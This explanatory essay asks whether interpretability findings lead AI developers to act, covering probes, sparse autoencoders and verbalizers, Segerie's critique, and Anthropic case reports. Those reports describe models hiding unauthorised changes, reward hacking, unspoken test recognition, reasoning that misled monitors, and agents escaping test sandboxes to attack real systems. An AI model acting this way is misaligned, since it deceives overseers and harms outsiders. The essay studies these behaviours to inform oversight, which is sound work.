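# Do interpretability findings lead AI developers to make safer systems? Incentives and the limits of voluntary disclosure

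## What is an interpretability finding, and how could it change what a developer does?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. An interpretability finding is such an explanation for a particular model, for example that it selects a rhyme before it starts the line, or that it registers a prompt as a test but doesn't mention this in its answer. Many researchers hope that these findings will make AI systems safer, but that requires somebody to act on them by retraining the model, delaying its release, warning its users or writing a rule. That person usually either works for the company that built the model or has to persuade it to act. The companies that train the most capable general models, known as frontier developers, each have a team that studies their own systems. They also decide for themselves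 when to report worrying behaviour, with very light federal regulation in the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026.

### Why developers do not understand their own models

A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer trains it by showing it text, measuring how badly it predicts the next word, and shifting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions the model writes fluently, and further training then rewards the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by 29 researchers, none of this requires anyone to know how the parameters do the job. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic,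 repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". The developer chooses the training conditions but does not know beforehand what structure they will produce.

Developers can at least inspect that structure. As a model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the developer can record them all. White-box evidence comes from these internals, whereas behavioural evidence comes from the outputs and actions researchers observe when they give the model a task.

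Behavioural testing is weak at detecting deceit. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which can teach the questioner something but is plainly unreliable. A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour doesn't show how it will act in ordinary use, and its written reasoning may not reveal that it recognised the test. White-box evidence could reveal this. It can also distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. Two models may give the same wrong answer, one because it lacks the fact and the other because training rewarded flattery, and they need different fixes.

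### Three ways of reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it (true and false statements, for instance), runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer, or stage of the model's processing. A standard statistical fit then finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that the score *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, is high for one group and low for the other. The probe needs only one weighted sum per word of new text, so a developer can keep it running while customers use the model. However, it detects only the property its training texts were labelled for, and a high score shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the model acts on it.

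Sparse autoencoders separate the concepts in a model's activations without needing labels. Amodei explains in his history of the field that a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations *h* as a sum of fixed directions, *h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*. Each direction *d* is a "feature", and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of features in use. Because only a few features can be active at a time, many of them come to represent one recognisable concept, and a person or another AI model names each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, including "genres of music that express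 discontent", and Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

The newest of the three tools turns activations into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two helper models, both built from copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to compute the original vector. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the Anthropic team first gives both a warm start. It cuts texts off at random points, records the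 activation at the last word and has another model summarise the text so far; the verbalizer then practises going from activation to summary, and the reconstructor from summary to activation. After that the loop proper begins:

1. The team draws a batch of activations *h* from the model under study.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each.
3. The reconstructor turns every description back into a vector *ĥ*.
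4. The training program computes the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It corrects the reconstructor towards the true vector, and it rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that left a small distance.
5. The cycle repeats with a new batch.

The paper measures success by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

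That objective does not reward truth, and the descriptions do contain made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs over several neighbouring words. They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", usually ends the second with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already pointed to that rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts. This is decent evidence that the text describes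 something the model uses, though it suggests the match is loose.

### Incentives and disclosure

An incentive is anything that makes one choice more or less rewarding to a developer than the alternatives. Examples include sales, legal liability, engineers' time and the company's standing with its own staff. Voluntary disclosure is publication that no law compels. It includes publication promised in a non-binding commitment, because the company can drop the promise without legal penalty. Mandatory disclosure is publication that the law requires, with an authority able to penalize companies that don't publish. A law can require a company to publish its interpretability findings without requiring it to do interpretability research.

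### Four routes from a finding to a safer system

Most of the arguments that looking inside models should improve safety appear in three texts. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is Evan Hubinger's interpretation, as an outsider, of the views of Olah, who then headed an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger now leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) gathers 19 arguments that were circulating among researchers. Neel Nanda, who compiled it, worked in interpretability and had ties to Anthropic. The third text is Amodei's essay of April 2025. The arguments overlap a good deal, and together they describe four ways interpretability could change what developers do.

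A finding helps a developer most directly by making a fault easier to fix. In Hubinger's account, Olah valued interpretability above all because it gives the developer a "mulligan", the golfer's free second shot. Before release, the company inspects what the model has learned, and if the model has picked up a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, the company discards it and trains another. Olah also hoped to give models feedback on how they reach an answer, though he saw a danger that they would learn only to look transparent. Nanda lists a broader version under the name "force-multiplier on alignment research": researchers get much richer data if they can see why a model misbehaves, not just that it does. The developer only has to want the fault removed, for whatever reason, and the finding saves it some trial and error.

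A finding may also make the product better. Olah hoped for "deliberate design", in which engineers improve models because they understand them. Hubinger reports that Olah also expected interpretability to speed up AI capabilities, but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this drawback. Amodei argues that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, and that it is a legal bar in mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked the prospect should invest in it too. Revenue is a strong and dependable motive, but whether it leads to safer systems depends on what buyers want explained.

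On the third route, a finding gives regulators, customers or the public grounds to put pressure on the developer. Hubinger relays Olah's analogy that people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing to worry about in a bigger pile, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when the analysis is missing. Nanda quotes the analogy in his list, which also includes two points more directly about outside pressure. If interpretability becomes easy enough, people may come to expect it as part of due diligence before a release, and regulators may write better rules once tools exist to audit compliance. Amodei adds that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the gravest risks, and so hard to rally support for dealing with them. He favours requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including interpretability tests. Outsiders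 can act on a finding only if it reaches them, and Sharkey and colleagues accordingly count selective transparency and corporate conflicts of interest among the field's problems.

Finally, a finding may help rival developers coordinate by giving them shared evidence. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, so each has reason to carry on even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Nanda thought interpretability might help in two ways. Developers able to interpret each other's systems would find it easier to trust each other. Real examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive would also make it easier for the field to agree on caution.

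Nanda asked a small discussion group to rank his list. The group put "force-multiplier", meaning the help interpretability would give to fellow researchers, first and auditing for deception second. It put regulation second to last and trust between rivals last. Nanda warned that these were off-the-cuff judgements, and they should be weighed as such. Still, the people closest to the tools expected the most from helping other researchers and the least from two of the uses that depend on other institutions.

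### Segerie's objections, and the replies

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), by the French AI safety researcher and teacher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is the fullest critique of these hopes. Segerie repeatedly argued that nearly any goal on Nanda's list could be achieved sooner with a method that doesn't examine the model's internals. Auditors found the ways around chatbots' safeguards by talking to the chatbots. He wrote that if a laboratory announced tomorrow that it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so with ordinary prompts. He thought overseers would do better to keep models reasoning in plain English and then read the reasoning.

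He also doubted that a feature can be dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. Abilities that matter, such as hacking or awareness of one's situation, are properties of the whole system rather than of any single part.

Several of Segerie's arguments bear on the four routes. He accepted the "force-multiplier" theory in principle but said it depended on the other theories, most of which he rejected. Against the commercial case, he cited Stephen Casper, another critic within the field: no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in production use in a leading model in 2023, and the image generator Stable Diffusion screened its pictures with a crude similarity score against a list of forbidden concepts. If interpretability offered a more convenient filter, somebody would presumably have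 used it. He argued that anyone who wants coordination should work on it directly, and he thought a short public statement on AI risk had already achieved more than interpretability probably ever would. He granted that proof of a deceptive model could help bring about a slowdown, but insisted that there were other ways to get that proof.

He also quotes two other researchers on what happens after a successful audit. Charlie Steiner observed that if a developer discards a bad model without understanding what went wrong, it will probably get the same result next time. On his account, discarding the model works only for faults that the developer can explain as well as detect. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, pointed out that if a careful company finds its model dangerous and holds it back, a less careful one may build the same thing and release it. In that case, the careful company's restraint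 achieves little unless regulators or rivals also act on the finding, and Nanda's group ranked those uses lowest.

Segerie thought that interpretability work could also do harm. It might speed up capabilities, create a false sense of control, and serve as "safety washing", research whose function is to make a company's main business look responsible. He did like one use for it, outreach, because showing people strange failures, or simply that nobody knows how these systems work, makes the problem vivid. In effect, he conceded that findings could influence developers through outside pressure, which requires only modest science.

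Replies to the post differed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected the demand for a worked-out path to impact. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that a principled understanding of AI systems is how to make them safe by design. Ryan Greenblatt accepted more of the post's criticism. He wrote that to be useful, work that builds up from small components would have to explain something like 90 per cent of what training had put into a typical part of the model. He thought higher-level methods had a clearer case and did not need to succeed so completely. Probes seem to count as higher-level methods. Shah defended interpretability as a way to give other safety methods new capacities, such as finding the underlying cause when a model does something alarming. He wanted researchers to practise on real tasks because they will fail at them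 if they have misunderstood the model. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

Ngo's reply is hard to refute but gives little guidance. It is a good reason to fund curious people, but it doesn't show whether a company will act on what they find.

Segerie and Nanda have both since changed their views. Reviewing his post around the turn of 2025, Segerie withdrew most of his claim that publication would dangerously speed up capabilities, and softened his claim that detecting deception was "out of reach". Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He was also surprised by how well simple probes could detect that a model was about to misbehave, in a test on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. But he kept his main point, that he could not name a technique from the field that beat conventional methods on a realistic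 task. Nanda, by then head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. In December his team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and turned to problems where it could measure success, partly because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. Anthropic's researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and a note in their *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable.

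Segerie's main point rests on a comparison with behavioural tests, and the case for those tests has been getting weaker. They are the cheaper method only as long as models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 in transcripts where the model's words showed almost none. If that holds up, reading a model's reasoning, Segerie's preferred safeguard, misses something important. Hubinger wrote in September 2026, in a post that Axios quoted, that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, including interpretability. Both statements come from Anthropic, which has a larger stake than most in being right about this. They address Segerie's doubts about using interpretability to detect what models leave unsaid, but not his doubts about coordination.

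### What would count as evidence

To test whether interpretability findings make faults easier to fix, one would compare investigators with and without the tools, on the same fault and with the same budget. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such an experiment on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a fault. Automated investigators equipped with natural language autoencoders traced the cause more effectively than the alternatives did. This supports the claim that the tools help with diagnosis. Evidence that they also help with repair would require a real product, a change that the developer made because of the finding, and a later measurement showing that the fault had shrunk. Company reports of such repairs are some evidence, but they are a skewed sample, because developers have good reason to report faults they fixed and very little reason to report those they found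 but left alone.

Commercial value should be easier to see. Evidence would include contracts that require an explanation, regulated uses such as mortgage lending that become possible because a lender can now give one, and probes that companies keep running in deployed models because they catch more misuse per dollar than other filters. Sales figures would not show that a tool makes systems safer, since a tool that keeps a chatbot in a brand's tone of voice also sells.

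For a finding to change a developer's behavior through outside pressure, someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a large customer, must first cite evidence from a model's internals, and the developer must then do something it had not already planned. Published release schedules and earlier commitments give a rough baseline for what it had planned. Alarm in the press without a change in the developer's behavior would show only that news of the finding had spread.

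Coordination between developers is the hardest standard for a finding to meet. At least two competitors would have to change their plans because of the same finding, and each would need a way to check it, on its own models or on the other's. When a rival adopts a published technique, it shows that knowledge has spread, which is useful, but the rival gives up little by doing so. A delayed release would be much better evidence of coordination, especially if each company had made its own delay conditional on the others'.

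## What have developers done after looking inside their models?

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which reports findings from inside its models in the system cards it publishes with each new model. In most of these cases, researchers found signs that a model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested or that a rule had been broken. Anthropic published the finding and did not change its release plans. The most disruptive interventions of the same period, such as pausing training and withholding a model, followed real incidents or tests of a model's capabilities.

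### Test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than its earlier models at recognising tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. This cast doubt on the good test results of a model the company considered its best-aligned at the time. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the behaviour was not malicious. The article mentions no change to the model as a result.

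Researchers can use white-box methods to measure how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They record the model's activations on prompts in which an agent notices that it is in a test, and on matched prompts in which it doesn't. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents test recognition. They then subtract that direction from the activations while the model takes its safety tests. If it behaves worse, some of its earlier good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes this experiment as routine, and the company had also run it on Claude Opus 4.6. It has usually produced a modest rise in some kinds of misbehaviour.

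Opus 4.6 is also the model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found was recognising tests but hardly ever saying so. Anthropic put it on general release. In a February 2026 risk report, the company rated the danger of the model abusing its access inside organisations as "very low but not negligible" and listed alignment audits among the safeguards. The white-box experiments were part of the audit, so if they affected the release decision at all, they probably helped to justify it.

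### Mythos Preview: concealment

The fullest record is for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Employees began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, and the company later counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Typically, the model took a reckless shortcut to finish an assigned task. In rare cases, it also hid what it had done. Researchers later examined transcripts from two of those cases with a sparse autoencoder and an activation-to-text verbalizer. Features they had labelled as concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while the model hid its actions.

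The white-box analysis added more in one episode than in the other. In the first, the model came across an answer that was off limits under its instructions, used it, and wrote in its reasoning that the result should not look implausibly precise, so the deceit was already visible in the transcript. In the second, the model erased the traces of a change it had no permission to make and gave a plausible technical reason for doing so. That transcript was ambiguous, which made the verbalizer's description, "cleanup to avoid detection", more useful. Anthropic's automated monitoring of coding sessions had found clear cover-ups at a rate below one in a million, so the white-box analysis seems to have explained episodes that were already under suspicion.

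Anthropic adjusted the training several times with these behaviours in mind, and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. It does not attribute any particular adjustment to the white-box evidence. Its researchers mostly failed to find the causes of the misbehaviour by looking inside the model, because the effect of a given feature often changed during training. In some cases they succeeded with a much simpler method: they searched the training data for phrases and commands typical of the misbehaviour, and found examples that had rewarded it.

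There was also no obvious way to use the features to fix the model. In one transcript, turning down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced the misbehaviour, because the model then tended to refuse the task. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so a weak signal can make the model more likely to take the risk and a strong one can make it refuse. If that is right, deleting the feature might remove some of the model's caution. Segerie's doubt that a feature can be dangerous in itself seems justified here.

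### Mythos Preview: monitoring during training

The clearest example of an internal finding leading to a repair comes from routine monitoring. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task. This can teach a model reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended. To look for it, Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts from the training run. A program flagged any transcript in which one of these features reached the top one per cent of its usual range. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the harmless ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Researchers then read the most worrying groups.

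In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. That solved the task, and a grader that looked only at the outcome would have recorded a success. But while the model considered the idea, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model internally represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

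Anthropic writes that it "sometimes mitigated" training issues found in this way, but it doesn't report how many it mitigated or measurements of the model's behaviour before and after. It also says it never trained the model directly on the feature readings, which is consistent with Olah's earlier concern about such feedback.

### Mythos Preview: the 29 per cent

Anthropic also estimated that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview's internal state represented the possibility that it was being tested, but its text did not mention this. Researchers first removed the scenarios that openly mentioned testing. They then ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader searched the resulting descriptions for signs of an evaluation.

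The percentage depends heavily on the unit counted. The 29 per cent appears to be a share of conversations as the model saw them, since 71.3 per cent of those showed no unspoken recognition. Of single turns, 7.6 per cent showed recognition, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any recognition. Transformer wrote that Mythos Preview seemed more aware of tests than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had not applied the new method to earlier models, so the 29 per cent is not evidence of an increase. Results from a separate probe for test recognition agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

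Anthropic also ran the suppression experiment on an early version. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model was more willing to help people misuse it, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6. Given its other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the 29 per cent was low enough for it to understand the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. That may be right. The practical result of the finding was a caveat in the system card.

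### Mythos 5: signs of unspoken doubt

The main white-box analysis of Mythos 5 came after an incident, when selected customers already had the model. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had uncovered three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All three happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

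Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely believed them. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that account and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing a task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had caused real companies' machines to install harmful software.

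The best evidence for the new diagnosis was behavioural. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this for about 1 per cent. The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with edited evidence. From one point, stronger signs of a real system made the model acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but barely changed how often it went ahead. Only a blunt statement that the target was a live public system stopped the original attack, and in 22 per cent of those replays the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

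The white-box results gave weak support to the same conclusion. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. Another tool, which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word, detected words of doubt such as "probably" slightly more often where the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in a matched control). When researchers questioned the model about what it was doing, 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers showed steady signs of rationalisation. Anthropic notes that this last result may have a harmless explanation, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on and the tool may have just described that text.

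Anthropic calls the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own and says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more. The white-box results therefore do not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was doing wrong, but they are consistent with its answers under questioning. For example, it admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the question came as a private note, against 13 per cent otherwise.

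After the investigation, Anthropic added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests, including tasks that can only be completed by going out of bounds. It also expanded the training that teaches models to stop when they reach a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic doesn't attribute either change to the white-box results, and the behavioural experiments would have justified both on their own.

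### What moved developers in other cases

Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but it did so because of the model's capabilities. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it for cyber defence. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction. The company judged the model its best aligned so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a rare lapse does more harm when a model is more capable.

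Ordinary monitoring also led to expensive decisions during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both habits were visible in its output. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, partly because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as faulty and restored them only after fixing them.

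The most serious incident to prompt a slowdown happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, its models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services. Investigators didn't need interpretability to see that the agents recognised what they were doing. In written reasoning quoted by Axios, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but it continued because its peers were doing it. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it put stronger security in place. Axios doesn't say how long the slowdown lasted or whether it delayed any releases.

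Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure also prompted the search through its own test runs. After finding the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had made internet isolation the default for its own and its partners' cybersecurity evaluations. This is closer to a shared response between rivals than any of the white-box cases, though each company was mostly dealing with its own failures.

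In a separate incident on 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test, after the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic later replayed the run from one point, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

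Anthropic also raised its published risk rating after the incidents. In April, when it reported the concealment features, it rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plans to release a stronger internal model, but was not slowing development broadly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic made the change several weeks before it published its white-box analysis of the incidents.

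Developers did not always act on behavioural evidence either. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one with early tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the variation the company usually saw between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable in behaviour to an earlier model, Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company called leaving the tasks out a mistake and wrote that it would not accept such a compromise in more powerful models.

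A more recent release also went ahead despite a warning about models recognising tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, though how it reported the matter is in dispute. Other results had improved sharply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

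| Case | What the developer saw | Visible without white-box tools? | What it did | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Frequent recognition of tests | Unclear | Reported it and judged it not malicious | None known |
| Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Unspoken recognition of tests | Hardly | Kept suppression experiments in later audits | None known |
| Mythos Preview, cover-ups | Features for concealment and manipulation | Mostly | Adjusted training in response to the behaviour | Already restricted |
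| Mythos Preview, training monitor | Features for deception, guilt and rule-breaking | Not always | Fixed some training issues | None known |
| Mythos Preview, test suspicion | Unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts | No | Reported it as tolerable | Already restricted |
| Mythos 5 (September 2026) | Weak signs of unspoken doubt | Largely, through replays and questions | Added tests and alignment training | Model already in use |
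| *For comparison:* | | | | |
| Mythos Preview, cyber skill | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Yes | Limited access to partners | Withheld from general release |
| Mythos Preview, reward hacking | Notes to an imagined reviewer | Yes | Discarded three days of training | None known |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Attack on a real company | Yes | Slowed its most advanced training | Unknown |
| Anthropic, July incidents | Access to real outside systems | Yes | Paused tests and some training, raised its risk rating | None known |

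### How much the comparison can bear

The table offers some evidence that developers act on incidents and capabilities but only publish what they find inside their models. However, there are few cases, and they are far from independent. All the white-box rows describe one company's models over about a year, and most of the facts come from that company's own account.

The two groups also differ in severity. The incidents in the lower half of the table had outside victims or exposed a capability that attackers could use at once. The white-box findings mostly concerned rare lapses in unfinished models, or suspicions that had little measured effect on behaviour. A company would sensibly respond more strongly to a break-in than to a feature labelled "concealment", however it had learned of either. Separating the effect of severity from that of the type of evidence would require a white-box finding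 as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, and no developer has published one. Mythos Preview's cyber skills had already kept it off the market, so we cannot tell from the record whether the concealment features would have done so.

Even when a model's behavior changes, the evidence that an interpretability finding caused the change is weak. Biased reasoning fell in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic was closely tracking it, and the company regards the drop as a side effect of other changes to training. If a finding comes just before an improvement like this, people could easily credit the finding by mistake.

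Anthropic has better evidence on one repair, from a fairly direct test. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of tasks that teach appropriate boundaries. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks averaged 2.8. The scores come from an AI grader and cover only 12 scenarios. The repair tested was extra training tasks, however, and no comparable experiment has isolated a repair that began with a white-box finding.

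Unpublished cases could distort the picture in either direction. Companies may have kept quiet about worrying findings they did nothing about, and researchers may have fixed other faults within days without reporting them. Anthropic does publish some disappointing results, including its noisy probe and its failure to trace misbehaviour to particular features, but nobody outside the company can say what share of its findings reaches a system card.

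### The case that the influence is hidden

On a more favourable reading, interpretability can make models safer without delaying their release. If white-box work catches a fault while a model is still in training, the developer can fix the task that taught it and release the model on time, with nothing to report. The monitoring of Mythos Preview's training supports this reading, as does the role of interpretability in company procedure. One of Anthropic's earlier risk reports includes exploratory interpretability investigations in its argument about the danger from its models. Before the company first let its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, it held the model back for a 24-hour review by a team that included interpretability researchers. One of their tests was an audit in which they suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. A bad enough result could have prevented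 internal use.

The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. However, Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The pre-release audits of Mythos 5 also did not reveal how badly it could misbehave. These failures count against the favourable reading, but less than they might seem to. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so it had no activations from that situation to read, and better tools would not have helped without better test scenarios.

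It is also hard to tell how much the training monitor added to cheaper methods. During the same training run, another AI model without access to activations summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated how concerning each was. It flagged attempts by the model being trained to extend its own access in about 0.2 per cent of training episodes, and some of the episodes that the features picked out involved such attempts. Anthropic has not published how many problems only the features caught. That number, with a list of what the company changed in response, would be the best single test of the favourable reading.

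One good reason to expect the number to grow is that a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that oversee it. When Anthropic ran its existing transcript monitor over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. This makes evidence that doesn't depend on a model's explanations more valuable, and interpretability is one source of it. A simpler remedy also worked on this transcript. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

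## When does it pay a developer to act on a finding?

A developer that finds a fault inside its model can retrain the model, add a filter, limit who may use it or leave it alone. Repairs take engineers' time and may hold up a release, while much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on people outside the company. A developer that cared only about its own profits would therefore repair the fault when

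*(p₀ − p₁) × L + G > C + D*

A repair pays for the developer when *(p₀ − p₁) × L + G > C + D*. Here *p₀* is the probability of a serious incident if the developer does nothing, and *p₁* is the probability after the repair. *L* is what the incident would cost the company in lost customers, clean-up and legal claims. *G* is any commercial gain from the repair, which is negative if the repair makes the model less useful. *C* is the cost of the work, and *D* is the cost of the delay. For society as a whole, the left-hand side also includes *(p₀ − p₁) × E*, where *E* is the harm to outsiders that the company would not have to pay for.

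### A worked example

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a company's coding agent sometimes makes unauthorized changes. A serious incident would cost the company $200 million and outsiders another $1 billion. At first the company only vaguely suspects a problem, and it thinks general retraining would lower the chance of an incident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Then a white-box audit suggests that the model also hides the changes, and the company raises its estimate of the risk without a repair to 6 per cent. Researchers later trace the behaviour to one batch of training tasks, which makes the repair smaller and quicker.

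| $ million, invented | Suspicion only | After the audit | After finding the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own loss avoided | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Commercial gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the repair | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of the delay | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| **Net result for the company** | **−20** | **−12** | **+5** |
| Harm to outsiders avoided | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| **Net result for society** | **−10** | **+38** | **+55** |

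The audit changes *p₀* enough to make the repair worthwhile for society, but the company would still lose $12 million by making it. The audit alone would have made the repair profitable only if its risk estimate had exceeded 12 per cent. Finding the cause changes *C* and *D* instead, which makes the repair profitable at the same level of risk. Nanda's discussion group ranked this "force-multiplier" idea first, and the arithmetic gives some support to their ranking.

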